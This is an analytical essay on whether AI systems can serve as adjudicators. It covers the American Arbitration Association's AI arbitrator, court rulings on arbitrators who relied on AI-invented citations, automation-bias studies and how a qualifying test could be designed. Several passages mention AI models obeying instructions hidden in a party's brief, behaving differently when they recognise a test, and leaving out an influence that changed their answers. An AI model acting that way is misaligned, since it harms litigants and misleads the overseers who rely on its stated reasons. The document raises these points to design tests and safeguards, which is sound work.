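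## Can people and procedures supply a capacity the machine lacks?

Human judges rely on others. Lawyers find most of the arguments, clerks look up precedents, a registry keeps the record of past rulings, and an appeal court corrects mistakes. An AI system that lacks one of the four capacities might likewise decide cases as part of a larger body that has it.

### Decisions that belong to the court

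The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011) how an organisation can hold views that differ from those of its members. Their best-known example is a panel of judges. Suppose a tenant must pay for a broken boiler only if the lease makes her responsible for it and she caused the damage. Three judges disagree:

| | Does the lease make her responsible? | Did she cause the damage? | Must she pay? |
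|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court voted on all three questions, it would find that the tenant met both conditions for paying and then rule that she need not pay. It can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and deriving the order from them. She then has to pay, although two of the three judges think she should not. If there were three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, the court would order payment even though every judge thought none was due.

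List and Pettit argue that a group which keeps its judgments consistent in this way can be an agent in its own right. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about the options, and controls which one it chooses. No single member has to meet all these conditions.

A tribunal that used an AI system could therefore have stable commitments even if the system had none. If staff sent back every draft with an unexplained departure from past rulings, the commitment would belong to the tribunal and would remain if the model were replaced.

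But a group can respond to the facts only if someone or something in it does. If none of the three judges had looked at the evidence about the boiler, no voting rule could have made the court's decision respond to it. Procedures can combine judgments and expose contradictions between them, and dividing a case among several readers may catch errors that one reader would miss, as the solver caught some of GPT-5.2's. Still, if the AI system is the only part of the tribunal that reads the file, the tribunal responds to the facts only as well as the system does.

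### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association runs the best-documented arrangement of this kind. Its AI arbitrator became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. The association trained it on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

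The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the process:

1. The claimant files a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If the respondent refuses but the contract requires arbitration with the association, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator.
2. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies, with ten business days for each.
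3. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case, including a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on that too.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. The association replaces the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.
5. The AI analyses the main issues, and the human arbitrator gives it feedback on the analysis.
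6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

Parties who choose arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". In the 2025 version, the human's task was to review, validate and finalise that decision, and the February 2026 version added "revising as needed". On its web page, the association says that only the human decides the case. The rules and the web page can both be accurate only if the human is willing to depart from the AI's draft.

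The parties supply some responsiveness that the AI may lack when they check its summaries. Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 for extra work, and the AI's summary omits an email in which the owner approved it. The roofer will probably notice. But if the summary lists the email and the AI later treats it as only an enquiry about prices, the roofer cannot object, because the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. Only the human arbitrator can catch that mistake before the award. Afterwards, the parties can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

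There is little evidence on how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The association's web page still cites "early results" of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and savings of at least 35 per cent, which may come from trial runs or from cases that finished after March. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's claim that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a larger time saving. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right or how often the human changes a draft.

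The association plans to extend the tool to other industries and larger claims. In 2026 it also introduced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to give one party a non-binding preview of how an arbitrator might analyse its dispute.

### Arbitration without a human

Arbitrus, from the American company Fortuna Arbitration, resolves disputes without a human. Its makers, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), describe it in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* as a machine that "automates all dispute resolution". They claim that it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

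They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and report no invented citations, no incomplete responses and two sources that did not support the point. Their title shows that they were selling the product. If accurate, the results are a good record on citations, but an opinion that cites only real cases can still favour the wrong party. The scenarios also had no real parties with a motive to hide documents or plant misleading text.

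The claimed saving also depends on the human fee used for comparison. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a case worth less than $75,000, based on 21 hours at $500 an hour.

A party who wins before Arbitrus may also have trouble collecting. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that American courts might not enforce an award that no human had approved. She also noted that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce what the parties agreed to, which could include a machine's decision, but Evans thinks the Act rules this out.

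### When an arbitrator lets a machine write the reasons

Lawyers have long debated how much of a decision an adjudicator may hand to someone else. Under an old maxim, a person who receives a power may not pass it on without permission. Courts are now applying this principle to AI.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award. A care home in Montreal had claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the care home's association had given notice of the dispute years after a 90-day deadline. In support, he cited an article that could not be found, as well as three court decisions and an earlier award that did not exist.

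The formal ground for annulment was that Jeanniot had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed on. The care home and its association had also argued that Jeanniot denied them a hearing, but they withdrew that argument. Sheehan still relied on the principle behind it, that "he who decides must hear". Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that arbitrator's decision. Sheehan added that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. Arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks but must remain responsible for the reasons.

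Sheehan annulled the award even though its result may have been defensible. He rejected a separate argument that the result was contrary to public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. An error of law would not have justified annulment. The parties had a right to a certain kind of decision-making as well as to an acceptable outcome.

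Sheehan inferred from the invented sources that Jeanniot had delegated his authority. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* quotes a different account, which Jeanniot gave to Global Arbitration Review. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted the results. If so, the false citations show that he failed to check his sources, not that a machine decided the case.

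Sheehan's other reason for annulling the award holds on either account. The sources were central to the reasoning, and Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had looked them up. For the same reason, Sheehan said that an award need not be annulled if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point.

His general remarks about AI are less reliable. He wrote that computer programs follow programmed logic to a predetermined result and are therefore too rigid for discretionary decisions. Language models don't work like that, and their answers to close legal questions often vary too much.

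Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* suggests the ruling could guide courts elsewhere, because the Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. American courts may be more lenient. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government he doubted one invented citation would overturn an award there. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The following month, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

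### A human draft and a machine draft

An earlier South African case concerned a human assistant, Dario Milo, who describes it in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026). In 1999 he assisted an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds. Reynolds told Milo his views of the dispute, had him write a first draft of the award, and then edited it substantially. When the losing company found out, it accused Reynolds of delegating the decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had accepted that the assistant would do substantive work. The court said the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

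Reynolds had formed a view before Milo wrote anything, but in the American Arbitration Association's process, the AI produces an analysis before the human does. The human can still exercise independent judgment, but has to do so after seeing the AI's worked-out answer. The parties' consent makes this arrangement fairer, but it doesn't make the human's judgment more independent.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that they stay and that the order apply while the father sought an appeal. The judge's ruling on that second point contained about a dozen errors in its citations and quotations, including a citation to a case that did not exist.

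Three judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She thought he should first have the chance to explain himself to the body that regulates lawyers, and she sent it her judgment.

Opperman wrote that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". If a machine had been the true decision-maker, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. Her reasons rest on the judge's oath and the Constitution, so a more accurate machine would not meet her objection.

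She then considered the matter afresh under the actual law and reached the same result as the acting judge. Her remedy differs from the one India's Supreme Court adopted that month in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which she quotes. That court held that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if they had no effect on the result. The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But it treats a judge who weighed every argument and added one bad citation the same as a judge who left the whole case to a machine. Sheehan's test distinguishes the two better because it depends on whether the missing work mattered.

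Opperman's approach also shows how another person can make up for a failure to respond to the case. She worked through the father's finances, the timing of his actions and the effect on the children, rather than only asking whether the acting judge's ruling looked reasonable, and she could have reached a different answer.

### How often do people depart from a machine's advice?

A human reviewer supplies judgment only if they are able and willing to disagree with the machine. Some figures suggest that reviewers seldom disagree. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that prison staff in Catalonia rejected the risk ratings of an algorithm called RisCanvi in only 3.2 per cent of cases. But a low figure can also mean that the staff would have reached the same ratings on their own.

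An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, separates these explanations. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), studied 1,891 decisions about whether to require cash bail. An algorithm made a recommendation in every case, but the court saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. The court's decision differed from the recommendation about 30 per cent of the time when the court had not seen it, and about 24 per cent of the time when it had. Most of the agreement was therefore not due to deference. The recommendations did not significantly improve the court's decisions.

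Overriding an algorithm's advice is useful only if the reviewer does it in the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, and appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have.

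A complete answer may be harder for a judge to resist than the score or short recommendation a bail algorithm gives. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions often misled radiologists even though they were looking at the original scans. They had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

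Reviewers do better in some settings. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers and could see records of their own, so they had other evidence to check the score against.

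None of these studies tested a judge reviewing a draft judgment. A draft may influence a judge more than a score does, because it supplies reasons as well as an answer. The judge also no longer has to write the reasons, and according to Sheehan, people often discover their mistakes when writing reasons out.

### Judgment or only a signature

The number of drafts a reviewer changes is a poor measure of review. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 awards, each with two possible outcomes, and 100 of the drafts are wrong. Two reviewers each change the outcome of 63 drafts:

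| | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong awards issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 45 | 18 | 73 |
| Reviewer B | 18 | 45 | 127 |

Both reviewers look equally independent, but B makes the awards worse than they would be without review. A tribunal can tell them apart only if it knows which drafts were wrong, for example because it has planted errors in some practice files.

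The reviewer's reading material matters as much as her willingness to disagree. If she sees only the AI's summary and the draft, she can notice that the reasoning contradicts itself, but not that the summary leaves out the owner's email. She needs the original documents and enough time to read them. The American Arbitration Association's $2,500 fee covers its own costs and the human arbitrator's pay. At the $500 an hour that Gandall and colleagues assume, the entire fee would buy five hours, which is what they allow for the briefs alone. That may be enough for a dispute over one invoice, but not for a file with hundreds of exhibits.

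The order of work also matters. A reviewer who reads the file and notes a provisional answer before opening the draft can compare her answer with the draft's. If the two differ, she has to find out why. If she starts with the draft, she is more likely to look for reasons to accept it, as the radiologists seem to have done.

She must also be free to say no. A tribunal that expects her to sign 40 awards a day, or asks for a written explanation only when she changes one, makes approval the easy choice. Her signature then shows who is formally responsible, but it is little evidence that anyone considered the case.

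### Which capacities can others lend?

Susceptibility to sanction is the easiest capacity to supply from outside, because the people who run a system can lose their positions and reputations. The association can remove a biased or careless human arbitrator, although its rules bar claims for damages against the association and the arbitrator, much as judicial immunity protects judges.

A tribunal can also provide stability by following its past rulings, but others can hold it to those rulings only if they can see them. The association keeps its awards confidential, so a roofer could not easily find out that the AI had interpreted the same clause differently the month before.

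A human official can supply part of answerability by receiving the tenant's complaint, explaining the law and reversing the ruling. Whether she can also give the real reasons for the ruling depends on how she reviewed the case before signing. If she worked through the evidence and would have refused to sign had it pointed the other way, her reasons helped to produce the ruling, whatever led the AI to its draft. If she signed without reading the file, she can only guess why the AI ruled as it did, and the tenant is no better off asking her than asking the machine.

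Responsiveness to the case at hand is the hardest capacity for people to supply when the machine lacks it, because they can do so only by examining the case. A reviewer who reads the whole file and reaches her own view supplies it, but she has then done most of an adjudicator's work, and the AI is only assisting her. The less she reads, the more time the tribunal saves, but the more it depends on the machine's own responsiveness.

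A tribunal can avoid part of this trade-off by dividing the case between an AI and a person. The AI might calculate the interest on an unpaid invoice while the person decides which of two witnesses to believe. That works when someone can tell in advance which questions need a person, but the roofer's dispute would have looked like simple arithmetic to anyone who did not know about the email.

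## How high should the bar be for each role, and how could it be tested?

Legislators should set the bar for an AI adjudicator role by role, just as the law already tests a patient's capacity one decision at a time. An AI that overlooks an email in a roofer's invoice dispute may cost someone $40,000, while a similar oversight at a sentencing hearing may put someone in prison for years.

### What moves the bar

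The more harm a wrong ruling can do, the fewer errors a tribunal can tolerate. It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A company wrongly ordered to pay $40,000 can get the money back with interest, but a year wrongly spent in prison can't be restored. Even money can come too late, as when a claimant loses her flat while waiting for a benefit she was owed.

A right of appeal lowers the bar only if people use it. Let *p* be the share of rulings that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong rulings that the loser appeals, and *c* the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of rulings that stay wrong is

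*p*(1 − *ac*)

Suppose 5 per cent of rulings are wrong and 90 per cent of appeals against those wrong rulings succeed. If losing parties appeal half of the wrong rulings, 2.75 per cent of all rulings stay wrong. If they appeal only a tenth, 4.55 per cent stay wrong, so appeals correct very little.

Consent lowers the bar because people may take risks with their own money that a state should not impose on them. This is one reason Volokh would let AI decide arbitrations before it decides court cases. Both parties have to know what they are agreeing to and have a realistic alternative. Their consent does not cover anyone else the ruling affects.

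Other features of a role change which abilities an adjudicator needs. An adjudicator who hears live witnesses must question them and judge who is telling the truth. One with broad discretion needs a settled and defensible way of weighing considerations that the law does not rank. Broad discretion also makes testing harder, because several answers may be acceptable. If a ruling binds later courts, the adjudicator must consider people who are not parties to the case, because a mistake would affect their cases too.

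The table shows how these features usually combine in four roles, although the details vary by country.

| | Document-only contract arbitration | Benefits appeal | Criminal sentencing | Constitutional court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Usually money | A person's income | Liberty | Rights and the powers of government |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Mostly | Partly | Not for time served | Slowly, by a later ruling or an amendment |
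| Consent to the adjudicator | Yes, if both had a real choice | Rarely | No | No |
| Appeal | Very limited | Usually | Usually | None |
| Discretion | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Very broad |
| Live witnesses | No | Often the claimant | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Binds others | No | Seldom | Little | Yes |

### Four roles

Document-only contract arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association began, has the lowest bar of the four roles. Reasons-responsiveness is still essential and must include resistance to planted instructions and invented authorities, because the parties write the file and no witness will contradict it. Two companies that want a quick answer can waive written reasons, and agreement with earlier awards matters less because the award binds nobody else. The same file should still produce the same result twice. Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal errors, so the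 parties depend heavily on the first decision being right.

A benefits appeal needs a higher bar, even when the sums are smaller. The claimant often has no lawyer, did not choose the adjudicator, and faces a department that appears in thousands of similar cases. Stable commitments are essential, because two people with the same condition should not get different results in different weeks. Answerability is also essential, because the claimant needs the real reasons for the decision to work out whether to appeal and what medical evidence to look for.

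The system must also find facts that nobody has set out properly. A form might record that a claimant can walk 200 metres. A good tribunal member would ask whether she can do it twice in a day, and how much it hurts. A system that only weighed the form would reason correctly from a misleading fact. Sanctions can apply to the people who run the tribunal, as long as those people are independent of the department.

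In criminal sentencing, reasons-responsiveness, stable commitments and answerability are all indispensable. The judge must decide how much weight to give remorse, danger and harm, and sometimes whether the remorse is genuine. Appeal courts usually give sentencing judges some latitude, so an improper influence that never appears in the reasons is likely to survive an appeal. The people responsible for a system can face sanctions for its failures. But a sentence also condemns the offender, and people who think that only someone who could be put on trial may condemn another person will reject a machine however well it does in tests.

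Of all the adjudicative roles, a seat on a constitutional court requires the most evidence that an LLM is capable, because no higher court can correct the court's rulings, they bind everyone, and words such as "equal" or "cruel" leave a great deal open. This holds even though the work might look easier for an LLM, since the judges mostly read documents and listen to lawyers. The system must respond to legal argument, hold commitments that survive political pressure and change only openly, and answer to the public as well as to the parties. Examiners would struggle to show that it could do these things. Tests would provide less evidence for this role than for any other, because such a court decides few cases, competent lawyers disagree about the answers, and a model may remember the published ones.

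Even a role with a low bar can involve a hard case. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists conscience among six components of judging, which it describes as the capacity to see that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. According to the article, conscience hardly matters in most cases but is "the whole game" in some, and a case that looks routine can turn into one of these. For instance, the exhibits in an invoice dispute might suggest that the invoices disguised a bribe. A system that decides only routine cases must therefore be able to notice when a case has stopped being routine and pass it to a person.

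### Does AI lack what every judge needs?

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that AI lacks all of a judge's core abilities: the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to justify the result. She bases this list on the work judges do in democracies, and she does not rule out appointing a machine that could do that work. But she thinks AI will most likely never be able to, because it works too differently from a human mind. In her example, residents sue a chemical company over groundwater that they say has raised cancer rates. The judge has to hear distressed families, weigh competing experts and explain the standard of causation to people without scientific training.

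On fact-finding, Paar argues that a judge must adapt each question to the last answer and interpret a witness's voice and expression, and that nobody can properly interpret emotions without having felt any. If this is true, it rules AI out of sentencing hearings with disputed testimony and out of many benefits appeals, but not out of document-only arbitration or most constitutional cases. Paar also claims, more broadly, that AI does not understand language at all and so cannot evaluate even a written expert report, which would rule it out of all four roles.

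Paar's broader claim is harder to accept as a claim about performance. It relies mainly on philosophical arguments and the limits of earlier systems, whereas GPT-5's rulings in the car accident experiment changed correctly with the governing rule. Her point about live witnesses is more persuasive, but it also applies to human judges, who she accepts often misread witnesses' emotions. She also accepts that there is no reliable way to check whose reading is correct. A tribunal could test an AI system on recorded testimony from cases where the truth later came out, as Volokh proposes. Until someone has run such a test, a tribunal has no basis for trusting an AI system to judge credibility.

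Part of Paar's argument about legal skills is that machine learning infers patterns from past rulings, whereas a judge starts from the legal rule. That description does not fit an LLM that is given the statute. She adds that when the law allows several answers, a judge must choose "from within", while a machine can only pick the most likely answer or a random one. If she is right, AI could not sentence offenders or sit on a constitutional court, but it could decide the parts of a benefits appeal that follow fixed rules. Paar accepts that software works for some standardised procedures, such as certain tax calculations. She also concedes that a human judge's decision may contain a random element once legal methods are exhausted, so randomness alone does not distinguish machines from judges.

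Her claim about justification would exclude AI from every role with a duty to give reasons, leaving only arbitrations where the parties have waived that duty. She argues that giving reasons is part of making a legal decision, so a system that cannot make such a decision cannot justify one either. But she accepts that a system that had mastered fact-finding and legal assessment could also write up the result, so this argument adds little to her other claims. The planted-hint experiments support a more specific worry, because models in them left out an influence that had changed their answers.

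### A qualifying test

An independent body would need to write or collect cases that the developer has never seen. Published judgments are unsuitable because a model may have learned the outcomes in training. The files should look like those the tribunal receives, with missing pages and angry letters, partly because a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Some files should contain a problem that the system ought to refer to a person, such as the disguised bribe, so that the examiner can count missed and needless referrals. The system could also decide live cases in parallel with a human adjudicator for some months, without its rulings taking effect.

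For each case, the examiner prepares one copy with a legally relevant change and another with an irrelevant change, and writes down the acceptable answers before running the test. When Hu and colleagues tested irrelevant changes, they also measured whether errors affected some groups more than others. *JustEva* (2025), a toolkit for testing the fairness of LLMs on legal tasks, automates some of the statistics, and its developers found significant deficiencies in the models they examined.

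Running every file many times shows how often the answer changes by chance. Without that figure, the examiner cannot tell whether a new name or a better brief changed the answer.

The examiner should also pay skilled lawyers to try to make the system fail, using false precedents, hidden instructions and polished arguments for the wrong side. Even one success is serious, however many attempts it took, because if a phrase in a brief wins a bad case, other lawyers will copy it. A fault that affected one file in a thousand during testing could soon affect most of the tribunal's work.

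Experienced adjudicators should decide the same files as the AI under realistic time limits. Graders should assess all the rulings without knowing who or what produced them. A 6 per cent error rate is hard to interpret without this comparison, because the files may have been so difficult that people got 15 per cent wrong.

### What 299 trials without a failure show

Suppose a system decides 299 independent cases, drawn at random from those the tribunal handles, without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

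(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹

A system with a failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 4.95 per cent chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of completing 299 cases without a failure. A system that fails at least that often would therefore pass less than 5 per cent of the time. In this sense, passing supports a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the examiner allows one failure, the same conclusion requires 473 cases. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence requires 2,995 cases without a failure.

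A rate just under 1 per cent may still be too high. In a tribunal that decides 100,000 appeals a year, it would mean almost 1,000 failures.

The result is also weak evidence about uncommon kinds of case. If 2 per cent of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 299 will include about six such claimants. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent in that group, so the examiner should test such groups separately.

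The calculation assumes that success in one case makes success in another no more likely. Related cases break that assumption. An examiner might write 30 leases and make ten versions of each by changing the names and sums. If the system always gets all ten versions of a lease right or all ten wrong, the 300 files contain only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below about 9.5 per cent. When the link is weaker, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

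*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of files, *m* the number of versions in each group and *ρ* the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 files are worth about 55. Running one file 299 times is weaker still as evidence of accuracy, since it shows only how the system treats that file.

A new version of a model has different weights, so the old trials tested a different system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave very different results in the car accident experiment, although the same company made both. New instructions or a new legal database can also change the rulings. The examiner can start by rerunning the old files to find where the two versions disagree, but also needs new files, because the developer may have tuned the new version to the old test.

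Developers should not be able to keep trying until they pass. A system with a failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-case test on a single attempt, but a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts on fresh sets of cases. The body that runs the test should publish every attempt.

### Better than whom?

Volokh would appoint a system that does at least as well as the average human judge. The argument for this bar is that most litigants would otherwise get an average judge. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes the choice as one between flawed humans and imperfect machines. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the people now deciding benefits appeals, waiting until it is perfect leaves more claimants with wrong decisions.

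But an average error rate doesn't show which claimants are affected. Suppose judges get 10 per cent of cases wrong, with the errors spread evenly among claimants. A system gets only 8 per cent wrong, but those are all the cases in which the claimant needed an interpreter, so everyone in that group with a good case would lose. Setting the bar at the average judge also means accepting whatever human courts do badly, including the large differences between judges in asylum cases.

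Volokh would accept a system that matches the average judge, because the best people are scarce. But a tribunal can copy a good system as many times as it needs, and the copies may replace all its judges, including the excellent ones. Some people might therefore require a system to match the best judges. This argument is strong for a constitutional court, where a few people decide for everyone. For small claims, the higher standard could keep a system that is already better than most adjudicators out of use for years.

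The best judges are also hard to identify. If ten equally good judges each have a 90 per cent chance of being right in any case, and each decides 50 test cases, the top scorer will get about 96 per cent on average through luck alone. The examiner would have to identify the best judges on one set of cases and measure them on another.

An absolute standard suits faults that no tribunal should accept at any detectable rate, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a party's brief. Comparing AI with human judges helps little there, because human judges do not have that fault. But an absolute standard for every kind of error might exclude every human judge too, and legislators would have to set the maximum error rate without knowing what is achievable.

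For arbitration by consent and for benefits appeals, the most defensible rule is that the system should do at least as well as experienced adjudicators on the same files, both overall and within each group of claimants the tribunal can identify. It should also have no known fault that a party can exploit at will. In sentencing, matching the judges' average would not be enough, because judges differ so much over the same offender that their average is not an agreed standard.

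### Do people regard AI judges as fair?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two early experiments on how fair people think algorithmic decisions are compared with human ones. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a man called John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. On a seven-point scale, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in 2021, the gap was 0.58 points.

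In the second experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Neither effect differed clearly between human and machine judges. An algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia infer that better procedures could offset the gap, but a human judge who offered the same procedures would still have scored higher.

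They also found no evidence that the gap grew with the stakes, but the first experiment was too small to rule out a real increase. They estimated the gap at 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence.

Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more than half of the gap, while the feeling that John had been able to speak explained 2 per cent. This analysis rests on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check. If it is right, people may rate AI judges as fairer once they see evidence that the systems are accurate.

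In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision. Participants still rated human decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and ideas of fairness.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, reports an experiment in which people read a ruling about the use of a public park. Everyone read the same text, but some were told that AI had researched and drafted it. Those participants gave the ruling less moral authority and thought it less able to shape moral beliefs. The ratings fell less when participants were told that AI had done only the research. Avery asks whether law made by machines can keep its legitimacy even if it is flawless, and acknowledges that the evidence so far consists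 of a few surveys with modest samples.

Other recent experiments suggest that people readily accept AI with a human in charge. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but viewed joint human–AI decisions much like human ones. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Giving a human the final say removed the gap in perceived fairness, even when that person barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. These results differ from Avery's, perhaps because people can see a procedure as fair and still give the resulting law less moral weight.

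Acceptance matters because people are more likely to obey a court they consider fair, but it is poor evidence that a system is fit to judge. Avery's participants rated identical rulings differently, so a low rating need not mean that the ruling was bad. A high rating can be just as misleading, since a cursory human review reassured people as much as a careful one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate. Participants who read a short scenario also cannot check whether the system considered the evidence.
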